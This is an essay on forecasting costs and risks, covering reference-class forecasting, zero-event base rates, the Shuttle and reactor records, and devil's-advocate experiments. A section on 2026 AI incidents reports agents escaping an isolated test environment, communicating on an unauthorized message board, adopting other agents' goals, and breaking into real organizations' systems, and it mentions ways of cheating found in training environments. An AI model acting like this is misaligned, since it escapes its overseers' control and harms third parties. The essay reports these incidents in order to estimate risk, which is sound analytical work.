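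In 2002 consultants reviewed 50 large public projects for the British Treasury and found that capital costs had exceeded estimates by an average of 38 percent. The Treasury then told departments to correct their estimates using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg, who had cost records for 353 transport projects. He rejected 85 because of poor data and kept 252 from Europe and North America. At the 50th and 80th percentiles, his uplifts (the percentages to add to an estimate) were 15 and 32 percent for roads, 40 and 57 percent for rail, and 23 and 55 percent for bridges and tunnels. Flyvbjerg thought these uplifts were probably too low, since managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold their figures.

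*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use, which came within months. A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked the engineering firm Ove Arup to review the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoter had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base estimate and got £357 million at the 50th percentile and £400 million at the 80th. Arup considered even these figures low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and the tram was at a much earlier stage.

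The outcome is not a clean test of that forecast, because Arup reviewed Line 2, which Edinburgh never built as a separate project. In 2014 the city opened a single line made up of parts of Lines 1 and 2. It cost £776 million, far more than the £545 million the city had earlier budgeted for a longer route.

The 2020 update, by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, expanded the rail class from 46 projects to 355. The median uplift fell from 40 to 19 percent, while the 80th percentile rose only from 57 to 60 percent. The new median puts the tram's corrected estimate at £303 million, less than the promoter's own £320 million. The promoter's allowance now looks reasonable as a middle estimate, though it still leaves out much of the risk of a large overrun.

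The update also gives larger uplifts for projects at earlier stages. For rail, the 80th percentile is 77 percent at the outline business case and 121 percent at the strategic outline case, the first of the three approval stages. An uplift of 121 percent would bring the tram's corrected estimate to £564 million. But these early-stage figures seem less reliable than the rest. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock alike, the 80th percentile is exactly 17 points higher at the outline business case than at final approval, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline case. Separate records would be unlikely to produce the same gaps for all five project types, so the consultants seem to have applied a common adjustment.

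The department had outside academics check the update. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, found the analysis rigorous on the whole but could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They noticed that two of the early-stage values for roads seemed to be calculated from final-approval values, and asked whether this was intentional. They also found values for different stages that agreed to 13 decimal places. They asked for a test in which the consultants would derive uplifts from some of the projects and check them against the others. This seems the most important of their requests, because uplifts can fit the projects they were derived from perfectly and still predict new projects badly.

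De Reyck and colleagues also compared the new average overrun of 22 percent with the guidance then in force, which recommended an uplift of only 3 percent for roads at final approval. The gap is smaller than it looks because the old uplift applied to an estimate that already included the expected cost of identified risks, so an uplift has to be interpreted together with the kind of estimate it corrects.

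Ireland's own record showed that adding an international uplift to its road forecasts would have made the budgets too large. Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *Reference Class Forecasting* drew on 124 national road schemes and found usable data for 40 at the planning stage and 50 at contract award. The forecasts included reserves for risk, and the median scheme cost 8 percent less than forecast at the planning stage and 2 percent less than forecast at contract award. The agency now compares an uplift from Irish data with a simulation of the project's identified risks, and experts judge the two together.

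Ireland has too few light rail projects to form their own reference class, so forecasts for them rely on international data. The National Transport Authority's *Cost Forecasting Methodology* (2022) includes reference-class forecasting in its methods for MetroLink, a planned metro in Dublin. The Irish Government Economic and Evaluation Service's *Transport Perspective on Reference Class Forecasting* (2025) also discusses the method.

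Bartlett and colleagues' workbook for Homes England divides a project into up to 139 categories of cost, each with its own uplift curve, and weights the curves by each category's share of the spending. Their example adds £25 million to a £100 million project. The project team controls £10 million of the addition and the agency holds the other £15 million, which addresses an old complaint about uplifts, that builders will spend a reserve because it is there.

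Oxford Global Projects prepared both the Homes England work and the British update, and Flyvbjerg and a colleague from the company advised the Irish roads agency. The three public bodies' use of the method therefore doesn't amount to three independent judgments that it works.

### Does it forecast better?

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with its main competitors, including Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation uses a computer to simulate a project thousands of times with costs drawn at random from estimated ranges. Earned value management projects the final cost from the money spent and the work completed so far. According to the Department for Transport's review, the test used 56 construction projects and four reference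 classes, ranging from a whole sector to a single company. Reference-class forecasting had the lowest average percentage error for both cost and time, and the single-company class performed best for cost.

The researchers also scored the forecasts on stability. Reference-class forecasting did best, but this means little because the method produces one forecast before work begins that is not revised, so it would be stable even if it were badly wrong. The method's advantage in accuracy depended on having a reference class that was large enough and similar enough to the project.

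Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran the kind of test that De Reyck and colleagues wanted. According to the same review, they derived uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and tested the uplifts on the rest. The method gave the most accurate forecasts before design work began. After design, linear regression and a simple neural network were more accurate, presumably because the details of the project had become more informative.

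Other results are less favorable. Walczak and Majchrzak studied 65 projects at a chemical company and found that reference-class forecasting suited only large, uniform groups of projects. In Saudi Arabia, a model built on the causes of past overruns outperformed it. Consultants who work with the method wrote the review, but they reported these results. They concluded that the best forecasts combine the record of past projects with a detailed analysis of the new one.

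All these researchers applied the method to completed projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined overruns after Britain made the method compulsory, using 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 percent, compared with 38 percent in the Treasury's earlier review.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit. The Treasury's 50 projects came from public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included a reserve, which makes the overrun smaller even if the forecast is no more accurate. If a road has a base estimate of £100 million and costs £130 million, its overrun is 30 percent, but adding a £15 million reserve to the budget reduces the measured overrun to 13 percent.

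Park's figures on how many projects stayed within budget are more useful. The British budgets were meant to have a 50 percent chance of being enough, and 62 percent of the 39 projects stayed within them. With so few projects, a true 50 percent chance would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten, so the budgets were roughly as safe as intended. In the United States, where planners used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed for 70 percent, only 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within budget. British results ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, so the uplifts seem to have centered the estimates about right without making individual projects much easier to predict.

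Themsen, whom Park cites among the method's critics, however, studied the cost estimates for a Danish public megaproject and concluded in 2019 that reference-class forecasting had been inaccurate. One project can show that an official-looking uplift does not guarantee an accurate estimate, but it can't refute a method that gives only probabilities, since costs should exceed a budget set at the 80th percentile one time in five.

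The most relevant study for risk assessment may be Chang and colleagues (2016), also in the department's review, because its participants judged how likely events were, as risk assessors do. The study involved 399 people forecasting political events. Training in probabilistic reasoning made their forecasts more accurate, and the use of comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the gain.

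### Disputes over the class and the data

The corrected estimate can depend on which past projects the forecaster counts as similar. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance groups guided buses on rubber wheels with roads and those on tracks with rail. For a scheme estimated at £100 million, the corrected estimate at the 80th percentile is £132 million using the road class and £157 million using the rail class. The guidance warns that giving planners discretion can reintroduce optimism.

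Supporters reply that statistical tests can show which projects belong together, but these tests are weak when there are few projects. The six British bridges and tunnels in the 2020 data had an average overrun of 60 percent, against 28 percent for the international class of 117. The difference was not statistically significant, so the consultants recommended the international class. But as De Reyck and colleagues pointed out about similar tests, a test on a small sample can miss a large difference, so this result does not show that the six projects are like the rest.

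Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar. Their work may help, but someone will still have to choose the reference class. A better safeguard is to have a person with no stake in the project choose it before anyone calculates the uplift. That person can also publish results for two or three reasonable classes to show whether the choice changes the decision.

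Old projects may also be a poor guide to new ones. The rail class in the 2020 update covers 1964 to 2011, and the buildings class starts in 1851. Flyvbjerg answers that forecasts of transport costs did not improve over 70 years of data. Transport Infrastructure Ireland likewise found no significant link between the date of an estimate and its overrun. But the Irish forecasts were far better than the international record would suggest, so organizations evidently differ. An organization with enough completed projects of its own should give them more weight than a large collection from elsewhere.

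Extreme overruns are a more serious problem for anyone applying the method to disasters. If 19 of the 20 projects in a class finish exactly on budget and the other costs eleven times its estimate, the median and 80th-percentile overruns are both zero, but the average overrun is 50 percent. If the analyst leaves out the top 5 percent as unusual, the average is also zero, and the record seems to show no risk.

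Real classes can be similarly lopsided. Half of the IT projects in the 2020 data had no overrun, yet the average overrun was 42 percent, even after the consultants had left out the extremes to stop a few huge values from dominating it. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme projects are part of the risk and suggested removing only values that look like errors. They also preferred averages to medians for setting reserves, because a median does not reflect how large the worst overruns are. Bartlett and colleagues at least report how often extreme cost overruns occur, which is in 4 percent of road projects, 20 percent of building projects and 43 percent of nuclear waste storage projects.

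### What the overruns are evidence of

Peter Love, a construction researcher, and colleagues dispute that bias explains overruns. They put more weight on what happens during a project, such as changes in scope, poor ground conditions and work that has to be redone. If a town decides halfway through to build a longer road, the extra money pays for the added length and does not prove that the first estimate was biased.

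Flyvbjerg argues that if such surprises were ordinary error, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and forecasters would have improved with experience. Transport Infrastructure Ireland takes the same view in its guidelines. Bad weather and poor ground are common, so a planner who leaves them out has underestimated the risk.

The argument about symmetry is weaker than it sounds, because surprises in construction mostly add cost. Suppose a planner correctly believes that a road will most likely cost £100 million, with a 30 percent chance of finding buried pipes that add £60 million. If the planner submits £100 million, three such roads in ten will overrun, none will come in under budget, and the average overrun across all of them will be 18 percent. Love and Flyvbjerg could agree on every fact about the road, yet Love could blame the pipes while Flyvbjerg could say that the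 budget should have been at least £118 million.

The disagreement over what caused past overruns hardly affects the size of the budget, because an uplift works as long as the cause persists. The cause matters more for prevention, because bad ground requires better surveys and a changing scope a new approval. De Reyck and colleagues recommend sending projects with major changes back to the first approval stage. Otherwise, they argue, the original budget should allow for the possibility of such changes.

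Deliberate understatement is harder to correct. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that reference-class forecasting reduces it too, if an independent body does the check. Flyvbjerg was more doubtful in 2006, because people who profit from a low number don't want to correct it. Once they know the uplift, they can also lower the base estimate to offset it.

To correct a risk rating in the same way, an organization would need a record of earlier ratings and what followed. Suppose the managers of a group of chemical plants predicted a total of 50 serious leaks over ten years, and 80 occurred. A similar plant that now expects 0.5 leaks in the next decade should raise its estimate by 60 percent, to 0.8. This method works for accidents that are common enough to count. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is hard to find for a new technology, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than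 any in the record. If the feared event has never happened, the assessor has no overrun to measure and needs another way to estimate a base rate.

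## Base rates for catastrophes that have never happened

The uplift formula gives a useless answer when the feared event has never happened. Suppose an AI developer has put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year for ten years, and no catastrophe has occurred. Its forecasts add up to 0.1 catastrophes and the actual number is zero, so the overrun is 0 ÷ 0.1 − 1, or −100 percent. Applying that correction lowers next year's risk estimate to zero. Pooling the records of several developers doesn't help if none of them has had a catastrophe either.

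When a catastrophe has never happened, an assessor can still work out how high the risk could be given that record, allow for mistakes in the argument that the risk is low, and look at related events that have happened. The results are rough, but often good enough to show that a claimed figure is too low.

### A limit from a clean record

Suppose an AI model completes n test runs without doing anything dangerous. If the chance of a dangerous act is p on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

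(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, as long as they had more than 30 patients.

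After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the true rate were that high or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower. If customers use the model a million times a day, a rate at the limit would mean 1,000 dangerous acts a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

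A limit of 3/n allows for an average of three events in the next n runs, however large n is. A developer whose models ran 100 million times last year without a disaster therefore can't rule out three disasters in the next 100 million runs from that record alone. This is a severe weakness when a single disaster would be unacceptable.

The upper limit is also too pessimistic to serve as a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest using 2/(5n) after n clean runs, or one in 7,500 after 3,000. They warn that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several upper limits. For example, if none of ten kinds of accident occurred in 300 runs, each has an upper limit of 1 percent, and the ten limits add up to 10 percent. But those runs had no accidents of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 1 percent. *The Role of Informative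 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk.

With AI, the larger problem is that the rule assumes the same risk on every run, while a developer may replace its model every few months. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had attacked real organizations' computer systems during tests. When it recreated such a situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models were safer, but the next change could raise the risk. A strict assessor would restart the count for each new model, and perhaps also when the developer gives an old one new tools, which could leave very few runs to count.

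Runs can also influence one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) that found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Some then adopted other agents' goals. A thousand runs that share information may be closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

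Few developers have enough comparable runs to support a claim of one in a million, so they have to rely on an argument, for example that the model lacks a necessary skill or that several safeguards would all have to fail at once. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a probability reached in this way holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

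P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.000011. That is roughly one in 91,000, or 11 times the claimed risk. More than 90 percent of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

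The two added figures are guesses, so this table gives the total risk for different values of each. The totals are in chances per million and assume a claimed risk of one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

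In the middle case, the developer gains almost nothing by refining its claim from one in a million to one in a billion, because the total risk only falls from 11 per million to 10. A second argument would help much more. If it also had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, both arguments would be flawed in only one of 10,000 cases, and the total would fall to about 1.1 per million. But two arguments from the same team often share an assumption, such as that the model does not hide its abilities during tests, and both can fail if that assumption is false.

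Ord and his co-authors collected evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Long arguments are also more likely to contain an error than they appear to be. The argument in a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had about 30 steps and concluded that the machine had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

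The collider's safety case contained a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, which is weaker evidence than it seems because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the gap, and their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than before. The formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

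Ord and colleagues concede that this figure is the hardest to estimate. They also consider the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They answer that a claimed risk close to zero can hardly fall but can rise a great deal. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how much to raise the estimate, and the table shows that the answer can vary a thousandfold.

The formula is more useful in reverse. If a developer wants to keep the total risk below two in a million and accepts a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, it has to believe that the risk would be at most about one in 10,000 if the argument is flawed. A reviewer can then ask why it believes this. A good answer would describe something that limits the harm even if the main argument fails, such as the ability to shut the model down quickly. Without such a reason, extremely small probabilities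 mean little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one can be that confident of having made no mistake.

### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Old risk assessments whose outcomes are now known give some idea of how wrong a confident estimate can be. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers as low as 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in all, and NASA lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 67.

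Under the managers' figure, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights was about one in a million, and under the engineers' figure it was 39 percent. Hindsight may have helped the engineers, because Feynman questioned some of them after the accident. But the managers had no flight record to support their figure. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and after 24 flights without a loss, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12 percent on the chance of loss per flight. Feynman quoted a NASA document that argued instead that a vehicle carrying people must have a probability of success "very close to 1.0".

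One safety official had used a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought that careful work might bring the failure rate for a single booster rocket slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which makes the risk nearly 1 in 50 per flight. This is close to the Shuttle's final record partly by luck, since a booster caused only the Challenger accident. Even so, this rough reference class gave a far better estimate than the managers did.

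In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the US government, estimated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting per year of operation. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one such accident. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would have been about 8 percent.

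That result depends on what counts as an accident. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima gives five events, which would have had a chance of only 0.4 percent. But the same tsunami hit all three, so they were hardly independent. The study also covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was Soviet. The United States has had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's figure gives a 22 percent chance of at least one. The estimate was probably too low for the world, but the American record doesn't show that it was wrong for American reactors.

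*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI and considers the objection that the Shuttle's engineers had objective probabilities. It replies that the two cases differ only in degree, because the Shuttle had not been through large statistical trials either. That is fair, but the engineers had data from thousands of rocket flights, and AI developers have only recently begun to publish similar data.

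### What the AI incidents of 2026 can supply

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Four of the six runs accessed the same company's systems, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

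Nobody at Anthropic knew of these incidents until the review, and the first two organizations reached had not noticed them either. Someone applying the rule of three in June would have seen no incidents on record and calculated an upper limit of 3/141,006, or one in 47,000 runs. There were in fact at least six incidents, twice the three that this limit implies. The formula was fine, but it only works if someone would have noticed an event, and nobody had looked closely enough.

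The first review also missed some transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude. That search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

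| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Claude runs | 141,006 runs in the July review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 Claude incidents | 141,006 runs in the July review | 1 in 47,000 |
| 7 Claude runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. The lowest rate is reassuring mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts came from runs that gave Claude no occasion to attack anyone. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, in environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. The number of runs in those environments would be a much better denominator and would presumably give a higher rate. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of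 test the 141,006 runs covered. An outsider needs those details to turn the count into a usable base rate.

OpenAI's incident is even harder to express as a rate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, and about 700, or between 0.7 and 7 percent of all the agents, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But most of them joined after finding other agents' messages, so it may be better to count one incident in one large experiment. The figure of 700 is still useful for estimating how far an incident can spread once it starts.

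Near misses are easier to count than serious incidents because they are more common. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents in late May using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. These events would have been worth recording as near misses.

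Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) comes closer to such a list. It describes four kinds of less serious behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data, all with minimal impact in the cases found so far. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from near misses, an assessor multiplies their number by the chance that any one of them turns into a catastrophe. With 20 near misses a year, and a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 each, the yearly risk is between 0.02 and 2 percent. The chance per near miss is still a judgment, and basing it on the near misses that preceded famous accidents leaves out all those that led to nothing.

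Another organization's clean record can help bound the base rate only if it includes the number of runs. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, said after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests. Without the number of runs, readers can't apply the rule of three to that result.

Known faults in safeguards can help estimate P(not A), the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests in the July incidents had relied largely on a single layer of defense. It also reports that, during a month-long freeze in spring 2026, staff flagged problems, from broken tasks to ways of cheating, in more than 10 percent of the environments then used to train the company's models. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Many of these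 faults were probably harmless, so 10 percent is not the chance that a safety argument fails. But if an argument needed five sound components, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 41 percent. A figure of 1 percent for P(not A) would then need a good deal of justification.

Developers' safety tests can also be compared with later events. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as in these incidents. These are only a handful of cases, though corrections to developers' published risk ratings could add a few more. Recording every prediction in advance, including those that turn out to be right, would be more informative.

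### Choosing among analogies

The main objection to this approach is that an assessor can get almost any number by choosing a suitable analogy. The Shuttle and reactor records show how serious this problem is. In each case, dividing the actual rate by the predicted rate gives a correction factor, much like an uplift, that an assessor could apply to a claimed risk of one in a million.

| Past estimate | Predicted | Actual | Correction factor | Corrected risk, per million |
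|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle engineers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 | 3 |
| Shuttle managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 67 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

A developer that wants a low number will compare itself with the Shuttle's engineers, while a critic will compare it with the managers. The list is also biased, because people remember the Shuttle and nuclear power partly for their accidents. An industry that predicted a low risk and never had a disaster is much less likely to be on the list.

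As with cost overruns, the best reply is to have a disinterested person choose several reference classes and to show the full range of results. A developer that skips the comparison and takes its own estimate at face value has in effect chosen a factor of 1. Even a wide range can settle a decision. If the developer would want the same safeguards at 1.5 per million as at 1,500 per million, it doesn't need to know which analogy is right.

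If an organization would release the model at the lower risk estimate but not at the higher one, it has to explain why its assessors are more like the Shuttle engineers than the Shuttle managers. People can investigate this by finding out whether the assessors worked directly with the system, consulted any record of failures, or stood to gain from a low estimate.

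## Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

When a group seems to agree, often nobody is willing to ask whether the people behind a low risk estimate should be believed. Devil's advocacy assigns someone to ask, whatever that person believes. The role comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her.

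The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Hitchens was a genuine dissenter, someone who voices disagreement because they hold the minority view. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond very differently to genuine dissenters than to assigned critics, although other experiments have found that assigned critics are useful too.

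### What each procedure requires

A devil's-advocate review needs a finished plan and one capable critic. The University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* describes a version in which a manager proposes a plan and the critic checks it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. The critic then writes a report or argues with the manager in front of the decision-makers.

Dialectical inquiry is similar to devil's advocacy but takes more work. A second group writes a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, the two sides debate, and everyone then decides which assumptions to keep. The management researcher Richard Cosier considered the need for a rival plan the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without one.

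Suppose a chemical company's draft assessment rates a serious leak as very unlikely because two valves would have to fail together. A devil's advocate might point out that the same contractor services both valves and ask for the maintenance records. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that the valves tend to fail together and write a full assessment with its own estimate of the risk. The extra work can be worthwhile because a critic can find fault with any document, and managers can't tell from a list of faults how much to change the rating.

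Companies may struggle to find people for the second team. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that companies had anyone willing to contradict a plan completely. They proposed that two subgroups each write a plan and then swap, so that each argues for the other's. That should make the debate less partisan, but everyone would be arguing for a position they didn't choose.

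### Experiments in which assigned critics helped

Most of the favorable experiments compare these methods with consensus, in which people talk until they agree. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups analyze a business case, and judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied with the process.

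One explanation comes from *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), which compared each group's assumptions and recommendations with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of structured argument did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Reaching agreement apparently added little to what an average member could have produced alone.

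Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also supports the use of assigned critics. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. But they caution that the techniques also give a discussion more structure, which could explain some of the gain.

It is less clear which of the two methods is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from 50 years of research. The experiments favored devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that the field studies involved real leadership, which the experiments lacked. But a case study seldom shows what the same managers would have decided without the technique.

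Individual experiments are also inconclusive. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the methods in 25 groups and found that devil's-advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a business game, using 16 groups of students and eight of managers. The dialectical groups invested more in factories and research than the others, and participants were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 finding. However, investing more doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions, and each method had only four student groups and two groups of managers.

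A more demanding test uses a hidden profile, a problem in which each person has information that the others lack and the group can find the best option only by combining it. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more affective conflict (personal friction), which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that are already used to constructive criticism, although these teams probably need it least.

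### The same arguments from someone playing a part

Nemeth began testing the role in 1998. In the first experiment, four people separated by partitions discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. They could choose among eight levels, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone began below $150,000. Each participant read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance.

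In some groups, the other three members all agreed with the participant. In the rest, one of them argued for a high award, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, so the role seems to have strengthened the view it was meant to challenge.

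Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to test whether a more sincere advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. The researchers compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, nobody knew what the advocate really thought. In the second, everyone knew that the advocate actually agreed with the majority, and in the third, that the advocate believed the argument.

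People who had faced the genuine dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the advocates. The three kinds of advocate did about equally well. The result for the last kind is the most surprising, because that advocate held the same opinion as the genuine dissenter and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to dissent. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since no argument could persuade that person to change position.

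Using a script was the right way to isolate the effect of the assignment, but it also kept the advocates from investigating on their own. An assigned critic with two weeks to study the chemical company's maintenance records might find a fault that no dissenter in the room knew about. Nemeth and her colleagues showed that an argument is less persuasive when it comes from an assigned critic, but they did not test whether people would also discount a new fact from one.

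*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes another experiment on the role, with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. The researchers formed three-person groups in which either everyone favored the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups normally look for information that supports the option they already favor. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than the assigned role did.

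Confidence seems to be an important part of the reason, since people who are sure of an answer have less cause to look for evidence against it. The pre-mortem also lowers confidence, so it might widen a group's search for information, but this experiment didn't test that.

### How disagreement brings out what a group knows

The strongest evidence that real disagreement improves decisions, and not just the process of making them, is Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's experiment with 135 three-person groups of students. Each group had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The researchers wrote ten facts about each pilot and divided them among the group's members so that the best candidate looked mediocre to each member alone.

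| Candidate | What one member knew | What the whole group knew |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 3 points for, 3 against | 7 points for, 3 against |
| Each of the others | 4 points for, 2 against | 4 points for, 6 against |

Risk assessments can have the same structure. Everyone at a company may know about its safeguards, while each weakness is known to only one department. The safeguards then dominate the conversation because anyone can bring them up.

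The students studied their facts and privately chose a candidate. The experimenters used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Divided facts; all favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
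| Divided facts; members disagreed, and none favored the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Divided facts; members disagreed, and one favored the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

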